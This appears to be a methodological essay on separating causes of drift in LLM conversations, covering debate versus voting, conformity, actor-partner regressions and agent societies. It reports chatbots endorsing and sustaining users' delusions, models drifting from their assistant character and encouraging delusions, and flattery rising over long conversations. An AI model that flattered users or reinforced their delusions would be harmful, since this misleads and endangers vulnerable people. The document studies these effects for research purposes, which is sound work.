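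The control also doesn't separate the effect of the target's own earlier replies from the effect of the user's messages. Those replies still answer the right question when the requirements stay fixed, but when the user keeps changing them, the replies answer questions the user has since dropped. The target may then follow its own old answer rather than the user's old request. Replacing the target's earlier replies in the changing conversations would separate these two effects.

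Zhang and colleagues also found that a helpful simulated user can hide the problem. In 100 tool-use tasks, the model scored 0.697 when it received the final requirements directly and 0.594 when they changed along the way, but 0.720 when the user restated the full goal after the changes. These differences were only in partial credit, since the model fully completed 19% of tasks in all three conditions. Many simulated users sum up before they finish, so a study that uses one may overstate how well its target copes with changing requests. Reading the last user message in a few transcripts is enough to detect these summaries.

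### A four-condition plan

One experiment can combine these controls. Suppose a target's replies become more flattering over 20 turns with a warm partner. The researcher has the target answer the same neutral question after each of four different histories and scores only those answers, from 0 to 100. The scores here are invented.

| History | Partner's earlier messages | Target's earlier replies | Flattery |
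|---|---|---|---|
| Short | None | None | 20 |
| Long neutral | Neutral text | Neutral text | 24 |
| Own replies only | Neutral text | As recorded | 38 |
| Full conversation | As recorded | As recorded | 60 |

Going down the table, length adds 4 points, the target's own replies add 14 and the partner's messages add 22. These will always sum to the total rise, here 40 points, because each row is compared with the one above it.

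A fifth condition can show why the two influences are hard to separate. Suppose the researcher keeps the partner's messages, replaces the target's replies with neutral text and gets a score of 34. The partner's messages alone then add 10 points to the score for the long neutral history, compared with the 22 they add when the target's own replies are present. The target's replies alone add 14, so the separate effects total 24, but the two together add 36. The extra 12 points appear only when both are present. Perhaps the target treats its earlier compliments as a precedent only if the partner responded well to them.

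The separate effects can also add up to more than the combined effect. If either kind of history alone raised flattery to 50, each would add 26 points, for a total of 52, but both together would still add only 36. The partner's share therefore has no single correct value, and a study should report the partner's effect both with and without the target's own replies.

The partner helped shape the target's own replies, so the 14 points attributed to those replies need one more check. The researcher can have the target write a new history alone by answering "Please continue" for 20 turns, much as agents write alone in studies of agent societies. If flattery reaches only 28 with this history, the target's own habits account for about 4 of the 14 points, and the other 10 probably come from the partner's influence on the original replies.

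The neutral text needs testing as well, since unrelated messages from a partner made all four models switch more often in the game experiments by Lorè and colleagues. Running the long neutral condition with two kinds of text, matched in length by the target's own token count, shows whether the 4 points for length depend on which text is used. The researcher should also generate the answer to the full conversation afresh several times, as with all the other answers. If the study picked this conversation because its recorded ending was so flattering, the fresh answers will probably be less flattering, even with the same history.

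## Estimating influence from transcripts alone

Editing a history is useful only if someone can run the target on the edited version. That may be impossible if the developer has withdrawn the model or if one side was a real person who can't repeat the conversation. A reader who has only the transcripts can still score every message and check which earlier scores predict later ones.

### The actor-partner regression

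Psychologists who study couples have a standard method for this, the actor-partner model. Let x be the target's latest score and y the partner's latest score. The model fits two equations:

next x = a·x + p·y + c + chance

next y = a′·y + p′·x + c′ + chance

The actor effects, a and a′, measure carry-over from a speaker's own last message, and the partner effects, p and p′, measure the influence of the other side's last message. The earlier illustration of the loop used the same quantities, but here they are estimated from transcripts. Kirk and colleagues' carry-over of 0.58 is one such estimate.

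*Analyzing Dyadic Sequence Data* (Fuchs, Nussbeck and colleagues, 2017) applies the model to 64 couples in which the woman had just been through a stressful test. For every ten seconds of an eight-minute film, observers noted whether she expressed stress and whether he supported her. Each behaviour predicted both itself and the other behaviour in the next interval. This suggests that each partner prompted the other, but it could also fit the "common fate" model the paper describes, in which a hidden state drives both behaviours. Her stress may have produced both her complaints and his support, and both may have faded as she calmed down.

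Self-play makes it even harder to separate carry-over from imitation. In the illustration, two biased copies start at 0 and always have the same score, so a carry-over of 0.5 with an imitation of 0.4 and a carry-over of 0.9 with no imitation fit the scores equally well. Real copies differ a little by chance, and the regression can separate the two effects only by using those differences.

### How similarity passes for influence

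Suppose that neither model influences the other. Each conversation has a topic that makes both sides more or less emotional, and each message's score is the topic's level plus independent noise with the same variance as the topic levels. The regression then gives actor and partner effects of 0.33 each, because both earlier messages carry some information about the topic and so help to predict the next one. More conversations would reduce the sampling error but would not correct the false estimate of 0.33.

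A trend common to both models can also look like influence. If both independently grow warmer with every turn, the partner's last warmth score helps predict the target's next one. Similar training can mislead too. Two copies of a model may respond the same way when a conversation turns to death, and whichever speaks first will seem to influence the other.

Shalizi and Thomas (2010) prove a general version of this point in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*. If Joey jumps off a bridge and his friend Ian follows, Joey may have inspired him, they may be friends because both love thrills, or the bridge may be collapsing. When the shared trait is unobserved, data on who did what and when cannot in general separate these explanations, even if every relationship is linear. Nor can they be separated by finding that Joey's behaviour predicts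 Ian's more strongly than Ian's predicts Joey's.

Subtracting each side's average for the conversation removes the effect of a constant topic, and subtracting the average for each turn removes a common trend. *Performance of the Longitudinal Actor–Partner Interdependence Model* (Ji, Revol and colleagues, 2025) uses the first kind of correction to separate a person's usual level from daily departures. Neither correction removes the effect of a topic that changes halfway through one conversation. The full model also needs a lot of data. When Ji and colleagues fitted 18 versions to incomplete diaries from 75 couples, 8 produced no estimates.

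These problems affect *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 390,447 messages from real chats between chatbots and 19 people who had shown delusional thinking. A model labelled each message according to whether it endorsed a delusion. In the statistical model, the influence of each endorsement could fade over later turns.

| Path of influence | Immediate strength | Turns until half is gone | Average contribution |
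|---|---|---|---|
| Person to chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot to person | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| Person to self | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot to self | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

The strengths and contributions are in log-odds, so an increase of 1.09 roughly triples the odds of an endorsement. Mehta and colleagues conclude that people trigger delusional exchanges and that chatbots sustain them, mostly by staying consistent with their own earlier messages.

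Staying on one topic could produce much of the same pattern. Someone may spend a hundred messages on a theory of machine consciousness and the next hundred on cooking, and within each stretch the chatbot's endorsements will predict one another. The labels may add to the problem, because the labelling model was also given the three preceding messages. It may label a vague "yes, exactly" as an endorsement only because of what came before it, which builds a link between messages into the data.

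Studying the two paths that end at the chatbot doesn't require the experiment on people that Mehta and colleagues rule out as unethical. A researcher could edit the chatbot's earlier endorsements in a recorded log and have the chatbot regenerate its next reply.

### What drifted in The Assistant Axis

Before fitting any regression, a reader should check whether the researchers assigned any conditions, because comparing assigned conditions is already an experiment. *The Assistant Axis*, for example, paired three target models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) with three models playing the user (Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5). Each pairing had 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four domains: coding, writing, therapy-like talk and philosophy about AI.

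The targets mostly stayed close to their default assistant character in coding and writing conversations, but drifted away from it in therapy and philosophy conversations with all three simulated users. The main exception was Gemma, which also drifted somewhat in writing, probably because users asked it for particular literary voices.

The researchers chose the domains, so the domain caused the difference. But this is a total effect, so we don't know how much came from the targets' response to such subjects and how much from users who became more insistent as the conversations went on.

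To find out what moved the targets, the researchers converted 15,000 user messages into numbers that represent their meaning. A regression on these numbers explained 53% to 77% of the variance in the target's position in its next reply, but only 10% of the variance in how far it had moved since its previous reply. The researchers conclude that the target's position depends mostly on the latest user message rather than on its previous position, though they acknowledge that the message depends on the conversation so far.

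The figures fit at least two other explanations. First, a message about tensors or grief reveals the domain, and the domains have different averages. If replies averaged 0 in one domain and 2 in another, with equal numbers of replies and a standard deviation of 1 in each, knowing the domain would explain 50% of the variance. Second, the target may stay where it is while the user's messages reflect its last reply. Those messages would then predict the target's position well but its movement hardly at all, which is the pattern the paper found. A better test would be an actor-partner regression within each domain, with the user's message and the target's previous position as predictors.

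The paper has stronger evidence that the target's internal state matters. In several case studies, the researchers replayed the same user messages while keeping the target's activations within their normal range. Qwen then stopped encouraging a user's delusions, so the messages alone did not determine the harmful replies.

Using three simulated users makes it unlikely that the drift came from one model's quirks. But all three had the same personas, topics and instructions, and the instructions gave their purpose as "evoking interesting persona behavior in your conversation partner". A user asking for a checklist has little chance to evoke such behavior, but in the philosophy conversations one user accused the target of "still hedging" and another demanded to know what the air tastes like when the tokens run out. As in FIGS, changing only the model would leave the instructions in place, and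 might also leave the politeness that simulators share, which *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) links to their falling back into the assistant's role.

Deleting the line about persona behaviour and rerunning the therapy and philosophy conversations would be more informative. If the drift remained, it would be harder to blame on users who were looking for it. Replaying real people's messages as fixed turns would test whether ordinary users write anything that moves the target as far. For now, the study supports the claim that emotional or self-reflective conversations can move these three models away from their default character without a deliberate jailbreak, but it does not show how often that happens with people.

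### Shuffled pairs

Shalizi and Thomas mention a useful check from earlier research on social networks, which measures the apparent influence of someone who is similar to a person's friend but could not have influenced that person. The equivalent for transcripts is a shuffled-pair baseline, which compares each of the target's messages with a partner's message from another conversation or another turn.

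The similarity scores below are invented. Each shuffled message comes from the same turn number as the real one.

| Target's message compared with | Turn 2 | Turn 20 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its real partner's message | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.16 |
| A partner's message from another conversation on the same topic | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.11 |
| A partner's message from a conversation on another topic | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.08 |

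A study with data from only the first row would report that the models converged by 0.16, but only 0.05 of that depends on their having been in the same conversation. Half of the rise also occurs between models in separate conversations on different topics, perhaps because most conversations end in thanks. Sharing a topic accounts for the remaining 0.03.

Even that 0.05 may reflect a narrower shared subject rather than imitation, as with contraction in Ko and Geiping's debates. The baseline can also hide real influence. When two biased copies reach 1.0 in every run of the illustration, messages from different runs match perfectly, so comparison with the baseline shows no influence even though four fifths of each score comes from the loop.

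Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026) used such a baseline in *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*. Pairs of GPT-5 agents took turns describing abstract shapes for each other to identify. The researchers built shuffled pairs by matching rounds from different games by shape and position in the game and, where possible, by number of turns and success. On average, 97.9% of the agents' turns in real pairs contained wording that both sides used, compared with 98.2% in shuffled pairs. For humans, the odds of such a turn were nearly seven times as high in real pairs as in shuffled ones.

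Without the baseline, the agents' 97.9% would look like remarkable cooperation. The result still doesn't prove that GPT-5 ignores its partner. Its turns were about eight times as long as human turns, so nearly all of them contained some shared phrase, and a measure this close to its maximum has little room to rise. The gap between real and shuffled human games may also be too large, because the real games averaged 78 rounds and the shuffled ones about 10, and a longer game gives any phrase more chances to become shared.

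The speaker's own habits are a simpler baseline. *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (Blevins, 2026) measures the probability that a reply contains a certain kind of word when the previous message did, then subtracts the overall probability that a reply contains it. In real ChatGPT conversations in English, the average difference for function words, such as pronouns and articles, was 0.068 for the model and 0.035 for users, so the model followed its user about twice as closely as the user followed the model. For nouns, the figures were 0.442 and 0.141. Shared topics can affect the noun figures more, because anyone who answers a question about a garden is likely to write "garden".

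### How much text these methods need

Similarity between two messages doesn't show which speaker influenced the other. Goodall, Luppi and Mediano (2026), in *Information Dynamics of Language Communication*, measure the direction of influence by hiding one speaker's earlier messages from a language model and recording how much worse it predicts the other speaker. In 300 conversations where one person asked another for a donation, hiding the asker's messages worsened predictions of the other person by 1.70 bits per token, while hiding the other person's messages worsened predictions of the asker by 0.05. The method measures predictability rather than persuasion. The measured influence fell when askers told personal stories, but Goodall and colleagues warn that this does not mean the stories failed to persuade.

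In *Toward Measuring Structural Drift in LLM Communication Loops*, Hafez, Nazeri and Wei (2026) combine a directional measure with shuffled controls. Let R be a message that one side receives, A its answer and R′ the next message it receives. The contribution of the answer is

contribution = 1 − H(R′ | R, A) / H(R′ | R)

where H is the remaining uncertainty in bits. Suppose that, given R, the next message is equally likely to be warm or cold, which is one bit of uncertainty. If knowing A as well changes the odds to 80 to 20, 0.72 bits remain, and the contribution is 0.28.

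Hafez and colleagues sort messages into two to four groups by meaning. They then replace every answer with one from another turn of the same conversation and leave the received messages unchanged.

| Replacement answer | Median fall in contribution |
|---|---|
| From a nearby turn that followed the same kind of message | 92.0% |
| Of similar length | 86.8% |
| Of similar length where possible, but different in meaning | 90.0% |

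The answer's length and the general kind of message before it therefore explain little of the measured contribution. A narrower shared subject might still explain some of it, because two to four groups describe a conversation only coarsely.

The method needs long records. In simulations with a fixed strength of influence, it detected the influence 24% of the time with 40 sets of R, A and R′, 44% with 100, 84% with 250 and every time with 800. Hafez and colleagues exclude conversations of fewer than 25 turns. That cutoff would rule out Ko and Geiping's 20-turn debates and every conversation in *The Assistant Axis*. The model's messages made a detectable contribution in only 25 of 58 conversations with a person, and Hafez and colleagues treat a failure to detect influence as inconclusive.

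Pooling short conversations helps detect influence. The study's only model-to-model data were eight runs of 25 turns. Together they gave 184 sets for each side, which was enough to detect a contribution in both directions. The test against chance shuffled answers only within each run, because differences between runs could otherwise have looked like influence.

### Why an intervention is still necessary

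Transcript methods can rank hypotheses, but they can't replace an intervention. A partner effect of 0.33 may mean that the partner influences the target or that both are following the topic. If a researcher replaces the partner's last message with one that scores a point lower, the target's next score falls by 0.33 on average if the partner influences it, and stays the same if both are following the topic.

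The ranking is still useful for deciding which experiment to run first. If real pairs are no more alike than shuffled ones on the same topic, changing the topic is a better first test than changing the partner. If the partner effect remains after both corrections and the comparison with the shuffled baseline, the first test should hold the partner's turns fixed. If nobody can rerun the target, a claim about what caused its drift remains a hypothesis, however many transcripts are consistent with it.

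## Debate studies: separating discussion from voting

Developers use multi-agent debate to get more accurate answers. Several model instances, called agents, first answer the same question separately. Each agent then reads the others' answers and revises its own, usually over two or more rounds, and the majority answer is final. Researchers who compare this result with a single agent's answer may credit the discussion with a gain that came from voting, from drawing extra answers or from giving each agent a second try.

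### What a vote achieves without discussion

Suppose a question has two possible answers and each agent is right 60% of the time. If three agents make their mistakes independently, the majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648

The majority of three agents is therefore right 64.8% of the time. This rises to 68.3% with five agents and 73.3% with nine, although no agent has read anything another wrote. Three agents debating for three rounds produce nine answers, so it is fairer to compare the debate with a vote of nine, at 73.3%, than with one agent, at 60%.

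Real agents tend to make the same mistakes, which makes voting less useful. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, gave 4,900 multiple-choice questions to five copies of GPT-4o. A single copy was right 75.1% of the time, and the majority was right 76.2% of the time. Five agents with the same accuracy but independent errors would have reached about 90%, even if each question had only one wrong option. But all five copies gave the same answer to 79% of the questions, and voting couldn't change the result on those. The benefit of voting therefore has to be measured for each model and test.

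### The martingale result

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, compared debate with voting on seven tests, including arithmetic, medicine and formal logic. They used five agents and nine versions of debate, which differed in who read whose answers and the number of rounds. The table gives average accuracy, using the best version of debate for each model.

| Model | One agent | Best debate | Vote without discussion |
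|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 73.8% | 76.9% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 62.0% | 69.9% | 72.4% |

Most of the vote's lead comes from two maths tests. On the other five tests, the best debate scores 1.3 points above the vote for Qwen and 1.5 points below it for Llama, so discussion made little difference outside maths.

Choi and colleagues explain this with a model in which each agent has an urn of coloured balls, with one colour for each possible answer. An agent answers by drawing a ball at random and putting it back. After each round, it adds a ball of the matching colour for every answer it has read, including its own. Its belief in the right answer is the share of balls in that answer's colour.

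Let S be the number of balls in the urn, p the agent's belief in the right answer and n the number of answers it reads. If the agents it reads, itself included, also have an average belief of p, then on average n × p of their answers will be right. The agent's expected belief after the round is

(S × p + n × p) / (S + n) = p

A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value, given everything that has happened so far, equals its present value. The standard example is a gambler's money in a fair game, which goes up and down without tending in either direction.

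For example, suppose five agents each start with three right balls and two wrong ones, which gives each a belief of 0.6. If four of them answer correctly, everyone's belief rises to 7/10, and if only two do, it falls to 5/10. The average over all possible outcomes is still 0.6.

The condition holds when identical agents all read one another. It can fail when the agents are arranged in a ring and read only their neighbours, because their beliefs then diverge. However, Choi and colleagues report that the result still held approximately in such debates.

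Discussion can change the vote's accuracy even when the expected belief stays constant. In the example, a vote before discussion is right 68.3% of the time. After one round, all five urns contain the same new mix, and a vote is right 66.7% of the time, averaged over the possible mixes. Each agent is still right 60% of the time, but the agents are more often wrong together, so voting helps less.

All this depends on each agent adding one ball to its urn per answer, whatever the reasoning behind it, so that a careful proof counts the same as a guess. The theorem describes agents that only count answers, and experiments are needed to find out whether real agents do the same.

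### Testing the assumptions

Choi and colleagues plot the five agents' average accuracy over five rounds as evidence for the martingale. Most of the lines are nearly flat. Qwen stays at 80% on the medical questions but falls from 49.4% to 40.5% on formal logic. A martingale can move up or down on any one question, but chance movements should mostly cancel out over 126 questions.

The plot also leaves out the most important step, the change from round 0 (the answers before any discussion) to round 1. Single Qwen agents got 81.4% of the arithmetic questions right, whereas the debating agents averaged 54.0% in round 1. On the other maths test, GSM8K, the figures are 87.1% and 77.4%. If these numbers are comparable, the first exchange sharply reduced accuracy in maths, and the flat lines show only what happened afterwards. Agents may have misled one another, or the longer prompts may have led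 to answers that the scoring program couldn't read.

The way answers are scored can, on its own, determine whether debate or voting does better. On GSM8K, debate scored 75.3% and voting 67.0% when Choi and colleagues extracted final answers the way an earlier study had. When they instead had every agent state its final answer in a fixed format, debate scored 88.7% and voting 94.0%. Anyone repeating such a study should read a sample of the answers marked wrong, separately for debate and voting.

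The urn model also assumes that right and wrong answers are equally attractive, but Hao and colleagues found a difference on questions where their agents had disagreed. Agents that had been wrong switched to the right answer in 33.1% of cases when at least one peer had it, while agents that had been right switched to a peer's wrong answer in 24.4% of cases. These figures are adjusted for how many peers supported the agent's first answer. GPT-4o therefore has some tendency to move towards the right answer, which a martingale rules out.

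### How discussion could help

Hu and colleagues (2025) used a different model and reached the opposite conclusion. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (Yoa, Sim and colleagues, 2026) discusses their work alongside the martingale result. In Hu and colleagues' model, an agent treats its peers' messages as evidence about an idea it can't observe directly, such as the correct way to read the question. Discussion raises expected accuracy if at least one message fits the true idea much better than any false one, and under some further conditions it beats the vote.

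Suppose a question has a true and a false reading, which seem equally likely at first. Three agents give wrong answers, each twice as likely under the false reading as under the true one. A fourth gives a derivation that is twenty times as likely under the true reading. The odds are then 20 / (2 × 2 × 2), or 2.5 to 1, in favour of the true reading. An agent that weighs evidence this way sides with the fourth agent against the other three, whereas an urn model would add three wrong balls and one right one.

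The two theories therefore disagree about whether a good argument can outweigh a larger number of bad ones. Hao and colleagues tested something close to this by showing GPT-4o constructed answers from four peers. GPT-4o was right 5.6% of the time when none of the peers was right, 14.0% when one was, 61.2% when two were and 89.2% when three were. Its accuracy mostly depended on how many peers were right, though constructed answers may be less convincing than a strong argument from a real debate.

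Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, changed the debate so that the martingale result would no longer apply. They trained agents to give a confidence score from 0 to 10 with each answer and to take the others' scores into account. In the urn model, a confident answer now adds more than one ball. If three of five agents are right in the earlier example, belief stays at 6/10 when all answers have equal weight. If right answers have a weight of 1.2 and wrong ones 0.8, it rises to 6.6/10.2, or about 0.65. Zhu and colleagues prove that expected belief in the right answer rises whenever confidence is positively correlated with being right.

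They also made the starting answers more varied by drawing ten and keeping five with as many different answers as possible. This raised the share of debates with at least one right answer from 79% to 91% for Qwen2.5-7B. But the selection discards useful information. If six of the ten answers are right and the other four include three different wrong ones, at most two of the five chosen are right. Agents that only count answers would do worse starting from these five. The proof that variety helps assumes that success never becomes less likely as the number of different answers grows, which is close to the conclusion. In ordinary debates, the correlation between variety and the gain from debating was only 0.07 for Qwen and 0.02 for Llama.

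With both changes, average accuracy over six tests was 76.0% for Qwen, compared with 74.3% for a vote, and 70.8% for Llama, compared with 68.5%. These gains don't yet show that discussion helps, because the vote used five answers from the untrained model, while the debate used ten starting answers, five rounds and a model that had been rewarded for correct answers on training questions from four of the tests. The debate still needs to be compared with a vote among the trained model's own answers that uses the same amount of compute. There is better evidence that the confidence scores help. Agents given the same varied start but trained only to pick the best answer, without a reward for accurate confidence, averaged 74.0% for Qwen and 70.0% for Llama.

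### The controls a debate study needs

| Control | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| A vote without discussion, at the same cost | The gain comes from drawing more answers |
| Revision without seeing any peer | The gain comes from second thoughts |
| The peer's answer with no speaker named | Agents react to repeated text, whoever wrote it |
| The same messages with authors hidden or exchanged | Agents react to the labels "you" and "other agent" |
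| Mixed models, compared with a vote by the same mix | The gain comes from adding a different or better model |

*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) ran debates with three agents and three rounds on 23 small models. Debate beat a single agent by 3.3 to 6.6 points on three of four tests. Against a vote of nine answers, the advantage disappeared on three of the four tests, and the vote won by 2.3 points on the fourth, which tested common sense. Even this comparison gave debate an advantage, because it used more tokens. The two methods wrote about the same amount of text, but the debaters also had to reread each other's messages, which brought their total to 3.4 times as many tokens. A study that compares methods at equal token use should state whether it counts only the tokens written or also the tokens read.

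Hao and colleagues had each agent reconsider its first answer under three conditions: with no information about its peers, with only its peers' answers, and with its peers' answers and reasoning. They then took a vote.

| Method | Accuracy | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 75.13% | 700 |
| Vote of five | 76.22% | 3,500 |
| Revision alone, then vote | 77.35% | 4,469 |
| Peers' answers shown, then vote | 77.18% | 4,522 |
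| Peers' answers and reasoning shown, then vote | 77.35% | 7,019 |

Full discussion and revision without discussion each beat the plain vote by 1.1 points. Compared with revision alone, seeing peers' reasoning corrected 107 group answers but made 107 others wrong. It raised the accuracy of individual answers on the disputed questions from 42.2% to 45.9%, but did not improve the vote. This is partly because about half the agents that kept a wrong answer when revising alone had no peer with the right one.

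The same control changes how one should interpret conformity, the tendency to adopt other agents' answers. On disputed questions, GPT-4o changed 46.9% of its answers when it saw its peers' answers and 37.0% when it did not. Of the agents that kept their answer without seeing their peers', 29.3% switched to a peer's answer when they saw one. Hao and colleagues call this strict conformity, but some of it may be chance, because an agent that keeps its answer once may change it on the next attempt. A second revision without peers would show how often that happens. The wording of the request also affects how often answers change. On another test, a neutral instruction to answer again changed 8.8% of answers, and an explicit request to reconsider changed 16.7%.

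*Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) compares debate and solitary reflection after the agent has read a message but before it has written any reasoning. For Qwen3.5-9B, 65.4% of the answer changes in debate were already settled by then, compared with 22.3% in reflection. In many cases, the reasoning that followed may have justified a switch rather than led to it.

Tests of conformity usually show a model several peers who all give the same wrong answer. In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, Hu and Qu (2026) kept the wrong answer but removed the peers. They gave six small models a question, then inserted six lines and asked again. The table shows how often the models changed a right answer to a wrong one.

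| Inserted text | Right answers lost |
|---|---|
| Request to double-check | 10.3% |
| Six neutral reminders | 19.7% |
| "The answer is B", with no speaker | 66.5% |
| "Person 1: The answer is B", and so on | 57.4% |
| The same answer from a panel of experts | 79.4% |

A benchmark that used only the expert panel would measure 79.4% conformity, though a bare statement alone produces most of it. Hu and Qu conclude that repeated text accounts for most of the effect and that naming a speaker adds little. However, a bare statement in a prompt may seem to come from the person who wrote the prompt, whom chat models learn to trust. That would explain why it worked better than the same statement from "Person 1". Putting the bare statement in a document that the user says is unchecked would help test this.

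An ordinary debate prompt tells each agent which answer is its own. Choi, Zhu and Li, who also produced the martingale result, tested the effect of these labels in *When Identity Skews Debate* (2025). When an agent and its one peer had disagreed, they counted how often the agent took the peer's answer and how often it kept its own. On medical questions, Qwen2.5-32B took the peer's answer 80.0% of the time and kept its own 19.2%. With the labels removed, the figures were 51.2% and 48.8%. In 18 of 20 combinations of model and test, the labels made agents favour the peer.

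With the labels removed, Llama still kept its own answer on the medical questions 15.7 points more often than it adopted the peer's. Two copies of the same model should show no such gap, because neither answer is then marked as the model's own. The gap could be chance, or the order of the two answers might matter. Swapping the labels and the order separately would show which, much as Lorè and colleagues swapped who appeared to have written each message in their games.

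The martingale result can still hold for a group whose agents favour their peers. If identical agents all read one another and share the same bias, every answer still receives the same total weight, so the group's average belief is expected to stay the same. The bias matters when it helps wrong answers more than right ones. For Qwen2.5-32B on the medical questions, hiding who wrote each answer cut harmful switches by 64.3% and helpful ones by only 14.9%.

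In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, teams that mixed different models overturned 63.7% of the wrong majorities from the first round, compared with 42.9% for teams made up of copies of one model. Different models may contribute better arguments, but a mixed team's wrong majority may also be easier to overturn. Copies of one model that agree on a wrong answer often share the misunderstanding behind it, and reconsidering the answer won't remove that misunderstanding. Having both kinds of team revise their answers without discussion would separate these explanations.

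### Persuasion or a return to the default

Debates about opinions have no right answer to vote on, so studies measure whether the agents' positions move. *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates* (2024) had GPT-3.5 play a Republican, a Democrat and a "Default" agent with no party, and repeatedly asked each to rate its views from 0 to 10. The Default agent held its position while the other two gradually moved towards it. The partisans moved in the same direction when the Default agent was absent, so its arguments weren't necessary for the shift, even though a transcript of the three-way debate would look like a moderate winning over two partisans. The partisans may have been losing their assigned personas and returning to the model's usual opinion.

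Leaving out the Default agent does not fully separate persuasion from a return to the model's default opinion. If that default is close to the Democrat's position, the Democrat could still have persuaded the Republican. A better control is to vary the partner's position. Suppose a Republican agent starts at 2, the model's default is 8, and the agent moves a tenth of the way towards its target each turn. Under persuasion, the target is the partner's position. Under a return to the default, it is 8, whatever the partner's position.

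| Partner's position | First move under persuasion | First move under a return to the default |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| 2 | 0 | +0.6 |
| 0 | −0.2 | +0.6 |

A debate with a partner at 8 can't show whether the agent is drifting towards the default or being influenced by its partner. A debate with a partner who already agrees with the agent can. If the partner's view is more extreme than the agent's, the two explanations predict movement in opposite directions. The partner's messages should be fixed in advance, because otherwise the partner may also drift towards the default and influence the agent to do the same.

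Another useful check is to keep the persona and change the model behind it. If agents are returning to their model's default, a different model should lead them to a different position. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) varied both the model and the political make-up of the group. It concludes that attitudes shifted because of both the models' own biases and interaction among like-minded agents. Both effects can therefore occur in one debate, and a study should estimate each.

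Agents without personas start at their default, so they should move less. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had committees of two or three newer models discuss 50 political and social questions without assigned positions. The agents' final choices matched their first ones in 92.2% to 96.6% of comparisons. This fits Ko and Geiping's finding that copies without assigned sides settle at opinions typical of their model. The result is weaker evidence that the agents resist persuasion, because copies of one model may have had little to disagree about.

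Qian's results also show why agreement is a poor measure of persuasion. Agents told to be friendly strongly agreed with the previous speaker in 70.7% to 96.3% of their replies, and agents told to be hostile did so in 9.5% to 19.3%. Yet in the two-member debates, agents changed their chosen option in only about 5% of turns. A judge that scored only the replies could therefore report consensus in a committee whose members had rarely changed their choices.

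## Agent societies: separating interaction from shared origin and human steering

Some studies put many agents, from a handful to a million, into one shared environment and watch for customs, factions or institutions. In a large population, these patterns may come from social influence, but they may also arise because the agents are copies of one model or because people are steering some of them. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns that it is hard to tell which patterns emerge from interaction and which the models reproduce from their training on human text.

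Copies of a model can agree perfectly without any contact. In one experiment, eight copies each divided a budget, with no discussion and no private information. When the program always took the most probable answer, three runs produced identical sets of budgets. If the agents had been talking, their agreement would have looked like a consensus reached through discussion.

### Identical copies with and without conversation

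That baseline comes from SocCogEval, a test that Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026) describe in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*. Each run uses eight copies of Qwen3-122B with the same system prompt and settings. In the Greenfield scenario, the copies sit on a committee that divides $10 million in community grants. In the Riverton scenario, they divide $5 million for a firm's transition to AI.

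In the main condition, half the agents receive one private brief and half receive another. In Riverton, for example, one brief stresses efficiency and the other stresses support for workers. The agents then hold six-message conversations in pairs over 30 rounds, always with a partner that has the same brief. A memory system carries information from one round to the next.

Each agent fills in a ten-question personality test, unrelated to budgets, both before and after. The answers give a score from 1 to 5 on each of five traits. Drift is the sum of the absolute changes in the five scores, averaged over the eight agents.

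| Condition | Runs per scenario | Drift in Greenfield | Drift in Riverton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Briefs and conversation | 8 | 1.68 | 1.63 |
| Briefs and solo writing | 5 | 1.45 | 1.43 |
| Briefs only | 5 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Conversation only | 5 | 2.41 | 1.36 |
| Neither | 3 | 1.19 | 0.98 |

In a sixth condition, all eight agents had the same brief and could all talk to one another. Zheng and colleagues use it only as a descriptive reference.

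With the briefs fixed, conversation raised drift by 0.917 in Greenfield and 0.912 in Riverton. In Greenfield, every run with conversation drifted more than every run with briefs only. Only one of the 1,287 ways to divide the 13 runs into groups of eight and five gives a difference this large, so the probability of this result by chance is about 0.0008.

In the solo condition, each agent worked without a partner and wrote three private messages per round, as many as it would have written in conversation. It reasoned about the budget, reconsidered from another angle, and stated its best current view. This raised drift by 0.688 and 0.713 over briefs alone, about three quarters of the effect of conversation.

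The remaining differences of 0.230 and 0.200 are not statistically distinguishable from zero (p = 0.14 and 0.39). Their average, calculated from the published run means, is 0.21, with a standard error of about 0.11, so the partner's contribution could be anywhere from nothing to about 0.45, half of the total. With this much variation between runs, about 15 runs per condition in each scenario would give an 80% chance of detecting a true average difference of 0.21.

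Even a clear difference might not come from the exchange. In each round, an agent in conversation writes three messages and reads three from its partner, while a solo agent has only its own. Zheng and colleagues matched the number of model calls but not the amount of text. Replaying partner messages from another run to each agent would match the amount of reading without any exchange.

### Why the total effect is smaller

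Agents with both briefs and conversation drifted more than agents with neither, by 0.492 in Greenfield and 0.646 in Riverton. These differences are smaller than the effect of conversation because the brief on its own was associated with less drift, by 0.425 in Greenfield and 0.267 in Riverton. In Greenfield, the effect of conversation was 0.917, and 0.917 − 0.425 = 0.492.

The brief probably makes the answers steadier. If an agent scores 3 on a trait half the time and 3.5 the other half, by chance, two tests will differ by 0.25 on average. Over five traits that adds up to 1.25, even though the agent hasn't changed. The blank copies' drift of 1.19 and 0.98 is noise of this kind, and the briefs seem to reduce it. But only three runs used blank copies, and neither reduction is statistically significant.

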